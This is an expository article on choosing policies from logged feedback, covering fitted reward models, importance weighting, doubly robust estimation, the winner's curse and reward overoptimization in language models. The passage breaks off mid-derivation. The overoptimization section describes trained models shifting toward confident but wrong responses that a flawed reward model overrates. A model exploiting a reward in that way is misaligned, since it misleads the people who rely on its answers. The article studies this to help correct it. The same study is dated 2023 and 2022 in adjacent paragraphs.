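# Choosing policies from noisy feedback: fitted reward models, doubly robust estimators and pessimism

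## What is being chosen, from which data and with which estimates?

Off-policy learning, a branch of statistics and machine learning, uses records of past decisions to choose a rule for future ones. The rule, or policy, maps a context (a patient's history, a job seeker's file, a chatbot prompt) to an action or to probabilities over actions. The records come from an older policy and show how its actions turned out, but not how the other available actions would have turned out.

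The usual way around this gap is to fit a model that predicts the reward of any action in any context, then choose the policy that scores highest under the model. However, that policy tends to be one whose reward the model overestimates, a problem known as the winner's curse. The two main alternatives are doubly robust estimation, which uses the model's errors on the recorded data to correct its predictions, and pessimism, which lowers estimates that are based on little data. Either might lead to a better policy, or only to a more accurate estimate of the chosen policy's value. To tell which, we need to specify which policies are being compared and what the recorded data contain.

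### The one-step problem

Each row of the log holds a context $x$, the action $a$ taken, and the reward $r$ that followed. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that places an advertisement on a page. The site finds out whether the visitor clicked on that advertisement, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. Similarly, a hospital observes the outcome of the treatment a patient received, but not of the alternatives. This setting is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. It has a single step, so the action brings a reward but does not influence which context comes next. A course of treatment in which today's drug alters next month's condition is a harder, sequential problem.

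Write $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in context $x$, and $r(x,a)$ for the true mean reward of that action there. The policy value is the average true reward that the policy would earn in use:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big].$$

The regret of choosing policy $\hat\pi$ is $V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy available. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) calls this the suboptimality gap.

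The size of the estimation error does not determine the regret. Suppose a fitted reward is too high by 0.2 for every action in every context. Every estimated policy value is then too high by 0.2, but the policies are still ranked correctly, so the regret is zero. A much smaller error that affects only one action can cause the wrong policy to be ranked first. Reducing the average error of value estimates therefore may not improve the choice of policy.

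Policy value is an average, and using an average is a decision about what matters. No estimation method can correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (Parnas, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that costs many low earners a little each month and gives a few high earners large gains. The intervention looks good by mean salary, although most people lose money. The paper proposes comparing outcomes by a stated preference rule instead, such as one that ranks death as worse than stroke and stroke as worse than a hospital stay.

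The log must also meet two conditions. First, the logging policy, $\pi_0$, may depend on the recorded context but not on hidden facts that also affect the outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail, and the log doesn't record frailty, the drug will appear worse than it is. Second, the logging policy must sometimes take the actions that the new policy would take, a condition called overlap. If the log has no rows for an action in some context, any estimate of its reward there is an extrapolation from other actions or contexts.

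### Language models as policies

A language model is a policy whose contexts are prompts and whose actions are complete responses. The model produces a response piece by piece, but much of the theory treats the whole response as a single action. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this simplification as a decision process of length one. The logging policy is usually the reference model, which is the model before training on feedback.

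Sometimes the log has the same three columns as the advertising data. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each row contains a prompt, a response and a reward, which might be success at a task or a user's click. More often the feedback is a comparison. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the reference model writes two responses to a prompt and a person marks the better one. People find it easier to compare two answers than to score either.

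Turning comparisons into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each response a hidden reward. The probability that a judge prefers response $a$ to response $a'$ then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ a' \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,a')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

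Equal rewards give a coin toss. A lead of one unit gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two units gives it 88%. To fit the reward, one searches for the function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. With $a_i^{+}$ for the winner and $a_i^{-}$ for the loser in row $i$, this means minimizing

$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,a_i^{+})-\hat r(x_i,a_i^{-})\big).$$

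Comparisons cannot determine the level of the reward, because only differences enter the formula. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that adding any amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change how well the model fits, but it shifts the estimated policy value by the average of $c(x)$. An estimated value of 0.8 from comparisons therefore means little by itself. The data can support a difference, such as the gain over the reference model on the same prompts, so Chen and colleagues subtract the average reward of a fixed baseline policy.

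Once a fitted reward exists, training looks for a policy that scores well without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta>0$ sets its weight. If the policy is free to take any form, the best one has a closed formula:

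$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a')/\beta}.$$

This follows because the objective for a single prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, at $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

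Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its fitted reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 0.2 in fitted reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. The reward's unknown overall level therefore doesn't affect which policy is chosen, but it does affect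 how that policy's value can be interpreted.

Solving the same formula for $\hat r$ gives the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry fit, where $Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons in one stage.

### Three meanings of "policy selection"

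Some authors use "policy selection" to mean finding the best action in each context. A job centre, for example, could estimate how much a training course would benefit each job seeker and enrol everyone whose estimate is positive. The resulting rule can take any form. Given a fitted reward $\hat r$, the policy maximizes it separately in each context, $\hat\pi(x)=\arg\max_a \hat r(x,a)$. An error in one context then affects only the decision in that context, but in every context the maximum may fall on an action whose reward is overestimated.

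Others look for the best member of a policy class. Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, consider organisations whose policy must stay within a budget, satisfy a fairness rule, or take the form of a short decision tree that staff can apply in the field. They restrict the class $\Pi$ to policies that satisfy the constraint and measure regret against the best policy in $\Pi$. If every tree in the class is crude, a policy with zero regret can still do much worse than an unrestricted rule. But choosing within the class may require less knowledge, because finding the best two-question tree requires knowing average effects in fairly large groups, and errors within a group can cancel.

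A family of reward models can also define a policy class. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (2020) starts from such a family and notes that each model implies a policy, the one that would be optimal if the model were true. One can then fit a model from the family to the rewards and take the policy it implies, or search the implied policies directly for the one with the highest estimated value. The two methods may choose different policies from the same class.

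The third meaning is a choice among a few finished candidates. The job centre might have three rules, each drawn up by a different department. For a language model, the candidates might be several versions saved during training, or several settings of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Schweisthal and colleagues study the choice of N for users who can draw samples from a model but cannot retrain it, such as a car manufacturer that adapts another company's model for an in-car assistant.

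*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares these tasks to the stages of supervised learning. Searching an infinite class of policies is like training a classifier, choosing among finitely many finished policies is like comparing trained classifiers on a validation set, and estimating the value of one given policy is like a final test. Any criterion that can be computed will do for choosing among a handful of policies, even if it is hard to optimize. But searching through millions of neural-network weights requires a criterion that an optimizer can improve step by step, and a statistically better estimate may not meet that requirement.

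### Two estimates of a policy's value

The analogy with supervised learning fails when rewards are missing. A classifier's test error is a simple average because the test set contains the correct label whatever the classifier predicts. But if a new policy picks an action that the log does not contain for that context, there is no reward to average. Two basic estimates handle the missing rewards differently.

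The plug-in estimate, which much of the literature calls the direct method, fills every gap with the fitted reward:

$$\hat V_{\text{plug-in}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

The plug-in rule treats $\hat r$ as the truth and chooses the policy that scores highest under it. If all policies are allowed, this policy takes the highest-scoring action in each context. According to Dudík and colleagues, the main weakness of the estimate is that the model is usually fitted without regard to the policy it will later be used to evaluate. It may be accurate for actions that were common in the past and poor for the ones the new policy favours.

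Importance weighting uses no reward model. It keeps the rewards that people actually observed and changes how much each one counts:

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}}(\pi)=\frac{w_1r_1+\dots+w_nr_n}{n},\qquad w_i=\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i).$$

If the new policy takes an action three times as often as the logging policy did, each row with that action counts three times. This weighting gives the right answer on average over possible logs, because the logging probability cancels: $\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}r(x,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)$. The cancellation requires overlap and correct logging probabilities. The estimate can have high variance, because an action that the logging policy rarely took can get a very large weight, and the estimate then depends mostly on a few rows.

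Whether the reward model or the logging probabilities are more reliable depends on the application. Dudík and colleagues observe that web companies often know their own past policy well, and sometimes record its exact probabilities, while clicks are hard to predict. For language models, the logging probabilities can be the problem. The recorded responses may come from a different model or a mixture of several, as Xu and colleagues note, and a commercial interface may return text without its probability. Both kinds of estimate can also be adapted to comparison data. Xu and colleagues define a policy's value as the probability that a judge prefers its response to the reference model's, and they estimate this either from a fitted preference model or by reweighting the recorded choices. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches.

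### A numerical example

In a small example, a log has 1,000 rows, all with the same context, and rewards between 0 and 1. The logging policy took action A 90% of the time and each of ten rare actions 1% of the time. The fitted reward is exactly right for every action except B, one of the rare ones.

| Action | Rows in the log | True mean reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
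| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Each of the nine other rare actions | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plug-in rule selects B, with an estimated value of 0.8, but B earns 0.5 in use. The estimate is too high by 0.3, and the regret is 0.1 because A would have earned 0.6. The new policy is also worse than the logging policy it replaces, which earned $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.5=0.59$.

A routine check of the model would probably have missed this error. The plug-in estimate of the logging policy's value is 0.593, which is off by only 0.003, because B makes up one row in a hundred. For a policy that always chooses B, the error is a hundred times larger. A reward model can thus be accurate on average over the log and badly wrong for the policy that the maximization selects.

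Importance weighting has a different problem with the same log. To evaluate the policy "always B", it gives each of B's ten rows a weight of $1/0.01=100$ and ignores the other 990. If one of those ten rewards had been 1 instead of 0, the estimate would rise by $100/1000=0.1$, which equals the true difference between A and B. For "always A" the weight is $1/0.9\approx1.11$, and the same change in one row moves the estimate by about 0.001.

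The table doesn't show whether the error came from chance high rewards in the ten rows or from a model too simple to represent B's true reward. A longer log of the same kind might not help. Chen and colleagues construct a case with two actions whose true mean rewards are 1 and 0, where the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the worse action appears in exactly one row. The better action's average falls below 1 half the time, and the worse action's single reward exceeds 1 at least 15% of the time. Choosing the action with the higher average therefore has an expected regret of at least $0.5\times0.15=0.075$, however many rows the better action has.

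## How does picking the highest estimate produce bias?

In the example with the ten-row action B, we could not tell from the table whether chance or a poor model had inflated the fitted reward. Either one is enough to produce the winner's curse. More data and a second sample correct for chance, but not for a model that makes the same mistake every time.

### Random error

Suppose $k$ finished policies all have the same true value $v$. Each estimate equals $v$ plus an independent, normally distributed error, whose typical size is the standard error $\sigma$. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the $k$ estimates belongs to the policy with the most positive error, so it is usually too high.

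The size of the overestimate follows from the distribution of a maximum. Measured in standard errors, the largest of $k$ errors is below $z$ only if all $k$ errors are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density $k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]-v=\sigma\,m_k,\qquad m_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz.$$

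The factor $m_k$ is 0.56 for two policies, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) uses the same integral to find that the highest and lowest of 100 draws are 5.015 apart on average. By symmetry, the expected maximum is half of that, or 2.51. An approximation on the same page gives an expected maximum of about 4.9 for a million draws.

If ten equally good policies are each estimated with a standard error of 0.02, the policy with the highest estimate looks about 0.03 better than it is. With a hundred policies, it looks 0.05 better, so the overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from ten to a hundred requires about 2.7 times as much data to keep the overestimate the same, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Neighbouring neural networks make nearly the same choices and share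 most of their errors, so searching through millions of network weights is not equivalent to comparing millions of independent candidates.

The bias does not depend on normal errors, independence or equal true values. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a two-step proof. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest estimate, then

$$\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)-V(\pi^*).$$

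The left inequality holds because no policy has a higher true value than $\pi^*$, and the right one holds because no policy has a higher estimate than $\hat\pi$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first averages at least zero.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions in which many bidders value one object, such as an oil tract, and the winner is often the bidder who overestimated it most. In 1984, Harrison and March described the corresponding problem for one decision maker with many options. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a choice delivers and what the decision maker expected from it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this version of the problem its name and calculated its size in simple cases.

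One of their cases has three options whose true values lie a fixed gap apart, with a standard error of 1 for each estimate. The original paper reported too small an overestimate for most gaps because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this, which raised the overestimate at a gap of 1 from 0.22 to 0.54. The table uses the corrected figures. Its last column multiplies the gap by the chance of a wrong choice, which gives a lower limit on the expected regret because the true value of a wrong choice is at least one gap below that of the best option.

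| Gap between true values | Expected overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best | Expected regret, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% | 0.21 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, but then any choice has zero regret, so a large overestimate is not a sign of a bad choice. Regret is largest when the gaps between options are intermediate, because mistakes are still common and each one loses a substantial amount of value.

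Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. If the prior is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and option $j$ has standard error $\sigma_j$, the combined estimate is

$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_j^2}\,\big(\hat V_j-\mu\big).$$

When all the standard errors are equal, every estimate moves toward $\mu$ by the same proportion. This removes the overestimate on average but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. Unequal standard errors can change the ranking. For example, with a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.2 shrinks to 0.54, while an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.02 shrinks to about 0.596, so the second option now ranks first. Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker needs a source for the prior,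 and that the correction is only as good as that prior.

### Systematic model error

The estimates so far were right on average for each policy. Estimates from a fitted reward model often aren't, because the model may be too simple to represent the true reward. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be, using an example with no noise.

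The action is a number $t$ between 0 and 1, which one can think of as a dose, and there is no context. The true reward rises in a straight line from 0 to its maximum $y_{\max}$ at dose $t_0$, and then falls in a straight line back to 0 at $t=1$. The logging policy chose doses uniformly at random, the log is infinitely long, and every recorded reward is exact. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, $\hat r(t)=\hat\beta t$, by least squares. Its slope is

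$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,r(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/6}{1/3}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

A rising line is highest at its right end, so the plug-in rule chooses $t=1$. The predicted reward there is $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$, but the true reward is 0.

If the peak is close to the right end, the line fits almost everywhere. With $t_0=1-\varepsilon$, the mean squared error is $\varepsilon(4-\varepsilon)\,y_{\max}^2/12$, which goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. For $y_{\max}=1$ and a peak at 0.99, the mean squared error is 0.0033 and the line accounts for 96% of the variance in rewards. The dose chosen by the new policy has a predicted reward of 0.995 but an actual reward of 0, while the random doses in the log had an average reward of 0.5.

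Bastani and colleagues concede that a real outcome would rarely drop so sharply over such a small change in treatment. Their example needed the sharp drop because it has only one dimension. With many characteristics per person and many possible treatments, a simple model will overestimate the outcome for some combinations and underestimate it for others, even if its errors average out, and the maximization picks the combinations it overestimates. They report the same pattern in a simulation of refugee placement and find the vulnerable method in nearly all the relevant papers they surveyed from one management journal.

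The log in this example contains the information needed to prevent the mistake. One percent of its rows have doses above 0.99, and their rewards fall toward zero. Averaging the rewards of the rows nearest to $t=1$ would reveal the problem. The analyst misses it by evaluating the policy with the same straight line used to select it.

### Why a second sample fixes only the random part

Sample splitting is the standard precaution against reusing data. The analyst chooses a policy with one part of the log and estimates its value with another. The strictest version that Bastani and colleagues consider uses a separate part for each of four steps: fitting a reward model for the search, running the search, fitting a new reward model for evaluation, and evaluating the policy with that new model.

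To see what this achieves, divide the error of a fitted reward into two parts:

$$\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)=b(x,a)+u(x,a).$$

Here $b$ is the average error over all the samples that the analyst could have drawn, and $u$ is the part that differs from sample to sample and averages zero. When the evaluation model comes from fresh data, its $u$ is independent of the choice of policy. A lucky error in the first sample is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. What remains, on average, is

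$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{plug-in}}(\hat\pi)\big]-V(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid x)\,b(x,a)\Big].$$

The systematic error $b$ is the same in both samples if the analyst fits the same family of models to each in the same way. The search favoured actions with a high $b$, and the evaluation adds the same $b$ to their value. In the dose example, both halves of the log give the same line, so comparing the two estimates does not reveal the error.

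Unlimited data has a similar effect. If the log keeps adding rows for the actions each candidate would take, the standard error of each estimate goes to zero, and so does the overestimate $\sigma m_k$. The fitted straight line, however, converges to the best straight line rather than to the true reward.

Using a richer model to address this problem introduces its own systematic error. Flexible models need regularization, which restrains the fit so that it doesn't follow the noise in the data. Bastani and colleagues show that regularization can create a winner's curse even when the model family contains the truth.

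In one example, officials send refugees to location A ($t=0$) or location B ($t=1$). Location has no effect on outcomes. The true mean outcome is $bx$, where $b>0$ and $x$ is a personal characteristic with a standard normal distribution. The fitted model has terms for $t$, $x$ and the product $tx$, whose correct coefficients are 0, $b$ and 0. Nearly everyone in the log went to B. For those people, $x$ and $tx$ are equal because $t=1$, so the data determine the sum of the coefficients on $x$ and $tx$ much more precisely than either coefficient alone.

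Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the usual least-squares fit, settles the matter by splitting $b$ evenly, because $(b/2)^2+(b/2)^2$ is half of $b^2$. The fitted reward is then approximately

$$\hat r(x,t)=\tfrac b2\,x+\tfrac b2\,t\,x.$$

For people in B this equals $bx$, which is correct. For people in A it equals $bx/2$, which is too high whenever $x$ is negative. The plug-in rule therefore sends everyone with negative $x$ to A and everyone else to B. The estimated gain over sending everyone to B is $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.2b$, but the true gain is zero because location makes no difference.

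The model predicts well on the log because almost no one in the log went to A. It is also stable, since a second sample leads to nearly the same coefficients and false gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the log grows, the prediction error can go to zero while the false gain stays above about $0.13b$. However, their proof makes A's share of the log shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so it does not describe one fixed problem with more and more data. If A kept a constant share and the analyst let the penalty fade, the model would eventually learn the right coefficients. The false gain is therefore a risk in any finite log where some actions are rare relative to the strength of the penalty.

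### False promises and wrong choices

In the refugee example, all policies are equally good, so the error produces a large false gain but no regret. In the dose example, the same kind of error leads to the worst possible choice. Overestimating a policy's value and choosing a bad policy are therefore separate harms. Reporting a false gain may lead an agency to disappoint its funders or spend money on a change that achieves nothing, while a wrong choice gives people a worse policy than they could have had.

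Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two for randomized experiments. They compare the winner's estimate first with the winner's own true value and then with the true value of the best option. The difference between these two errors is the regret. Adding and subtracting the best policy's estimate turns their identity into a sum of three terms:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)}_{\text{underestimate of the best}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{estimated deficit}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{false promise}}.$$

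The plug-in rule chooses the policy with the highest estimate, so the estimated deficit can be positive only if the search fails to find the maximum. If it succeeds, regret requires an underestimate of the best policy, an overestimate of the chosen one, or both, and together these errors must outweigh the estimated deficit. The table below applies the formula to the examples so far, with $y_{\max}=1$ and $t_0=0.99$ for the dose and $b=1$ for the refugees.

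| Example | Underestimate of the best | Estimated deficit | False promise | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fitted reward 0.2 too high | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rare action B in the ten-row example | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Straight line fitted to doses | 0.015 | −0.010 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Ridge regression for refugees | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the underestimate of the best policy and the false promise cancel. This happens with any error that all candidates share. If $e(\pi)=\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)$ is the error for policy $\pi$, dropping the estimated deficit gives

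$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;e(\hat\pi)-e(\pi^*).$$

A worse policy gets a higher estimate than a better one only if its error exceeds the better policy's error by more than the true difference in their values. Adding the same constant to every error doesn't change the ranking, because the constant cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

For a fitted reward, the cancellation goes further. The error in the estimated difference between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is

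$$e(\pi)-e(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)\big)\big(\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

Any part of the error that depends only on the context cancels when two policies are compared, because each policy's probabilities sum to one. A model can badly overestimate how well young job seekers will do and still lead to the right training for each of them, as long as it overestimates every option by the same amount. Errors also cancel in contexts where the two policies choose each action with the same probability. So only errors in the estimated differences between actions, in contexts where the policies differ, can change which policy is chosen.

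Shared random errors cancel in the same way. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overestimated by half that amount on average. If the errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero. Their practical example is a set of plans for developing one oil field, which all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds.

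A shared error does matter when one candidate does not share it. Suppose the current policy's own record shows that its value is 0.59, while a model estimates the value of every alternative 0.2 too high. An alternative worth 0.5 then appears to be worth 0.7 and replaces the better policy. The error also matters when switching has a fixed cost, because the decision maker has to compare that cost with the estimated gain, and an overestimated gain can lead to a switch that isn't worth its cost.

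The three terms also show what each remedy can do:

- Sample splitting after the choice, or subtracting the expected overestimate from the winner's score, corrects the reported value. The chosen policy is the same, so the regret is the same. In the formula, the false promise shrinks and the estimated deficit moves toward zero by an equal amount.
- A doubly robust estimator used during the search changes the scores of all candidates. It aims to remove the systematic part of both the underestimate of the best policy and the false promise, but the added weights can make the random part larger.
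- Pessimism scores each policy by a lower confidence bound, which limits the false promise at the price of a larger underestimate of the best policy.
- More rows for the relevant actions reduce the random part of both errors, while a better-specified model reduces the systematic part.

In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the best method depended on whether the goal was to estimate the winner's value or to minimize regret. They compared the unadjusted winner's average with several corrections, including cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose a treatment and another to estimate its value, then swaps the parts. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value when the two treatments were equal or differed by up to half a standard deviation of individual outcomes. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the unadjusted average was least biased. For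 regret, choosing the treatment with the highest unadjusted average was best whenever the treatments differed at all, because it used all the data to choose.

These experiments used a separate average for each treatment, so the estimates had random error but no systematic model error. The results support the plug-in rule for choosing among a few well-measured options, but they don't show how it performs with a misspecified reward model. Berman and colleagues also point out that removing bias usually increases variance, so a manager who requires strong evidence of improvement before replacing the current version may reject a better one.

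### Reward overoptimization in language models

Training a language model on a fitted reward searches over a very large set of policies, so the winner's curse is likely to arise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's scores first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

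"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used a fixed reward model as a stand-in for human raters. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in the stand-in's score followed $d(a-cd)$ for best-of-N sampling and $d(a-c\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where the constants $a$ and $c$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/(2c)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more labels led to higher scores. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline for DPO and related methods.

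Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the mechanism from the closed formula for the KL-regularized policy. Gans writes the fitted reward as a weighted average of true quality $q$ and a spurious feature $s$ that raters rewarded but that has no value in use:

$$\hat r(x,a)=\alpha\,q(x,a)+(1-\alpha)\,s(x,a).$$

Training then raises the probability of responses with high $s$ as well as high-quality ones. As the KL weight $\beta$ falls, the spurious part can come to dominate.

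The closed formula reproduces the rise and fall in a small example. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary response 79% of the time, a good one 20% of the time, and a confident but wrong one 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. The fitted reward is correct for the ordinary and good responses, but is 0.9 for the confident but wrong one.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Share of wrong responses | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
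|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 7% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.15 | 11% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 24% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 73% | 0.85 | 0.26 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the ordinary response to the good one, and the true reward improves. With a smaller $\beta$, the wrong response takes over. This calculation has no random error, so neither sampling more responses from the model nor refitting a reward model that makes the same mistake would help. Gans recommends a larger $\beta$ when the reward may be misspecified, which limits how much probability the wrong response can gain. But the best $\beta$ in this table is 0.15, and the fitted reward can't be used to find it because it rises in every row.

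## What does a doubly robust estimator correct, and at what cost?

A fitted reward model can make errors that are detectable in the log, as the straight line did near the highest dose in the dose example. The plug-in estimate uses the recorded rewards only to fit the model. A doubly robust estimator also compares the model's predictions with the recorded rewards and uses a weighted average of the differences to correct the estimated value.

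To see what this correction achieves, suppose someone chose a policy $\pi$ before looking at the log. There is then no winner's curse, because the choice can't have favoured actions whose logged rewards were high by chance.

### Building the estimator

For the context in row $i$, the model predicts that the policy will earn $\hat r(x_i,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$. The plug-in estimate is the average of these predictions. Each row also contains a recorded reward, and the residual $r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)$ is the amount by which the model missed it. A plain average of the residuals would estimate the model's error for the logging policy, whose actions fill the log. Importance weights convert it into an estimate of the error for the new policy:

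$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi)+\hat w_i\,\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The hat on $\hat\pi_0$ indicates that the logging probabilities may be estimates. The doubly robust estimator reduces to the plug-in estimate when every weight is zero, and to importance weighting when the fitted reward is zero.

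In the example with the misjudged rare action B, the model predicts 0.8 for "always B", and only the ten rows with B count toward the correction, each with a weight of 100. If the ten rewards average 0.5, the mean residual is $-0.3$ and the estimate becomes

$$0.8+\frac{10\times100\times(-0.3)}{1000}=0.8-0.3=0.5,$$

which is B's true mean reward.

The formula comes from the statistics of missing data. When some people don't answer a survey, statisticians can predict the missing answers from age and income, or give more weight to respondents from groups that rarely reply. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao combined the two approaches in 1994, and Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, cite them for the version that economists use to estimate treatment effects. In a log of decisions, the missing data are the rewards of the actions not taken.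 Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied the method to such logs, using a form that Cassel and colleagues had proposed for regression in 1976.

### The bias is a product of two errors

Write $\Delta(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)$ for the error in the fitted reward, and suppose that the analyst fitted both auxiliary models on other data. In a given context, the prediction $\hat r(x,\pi)$ is too high by $\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\Delta(x,a)$. The logging policy takes action $a$ with its true probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so the average correction is

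$$-\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\Delta(x,a).$$

Adding the two and averaging over contexts gives the bias:

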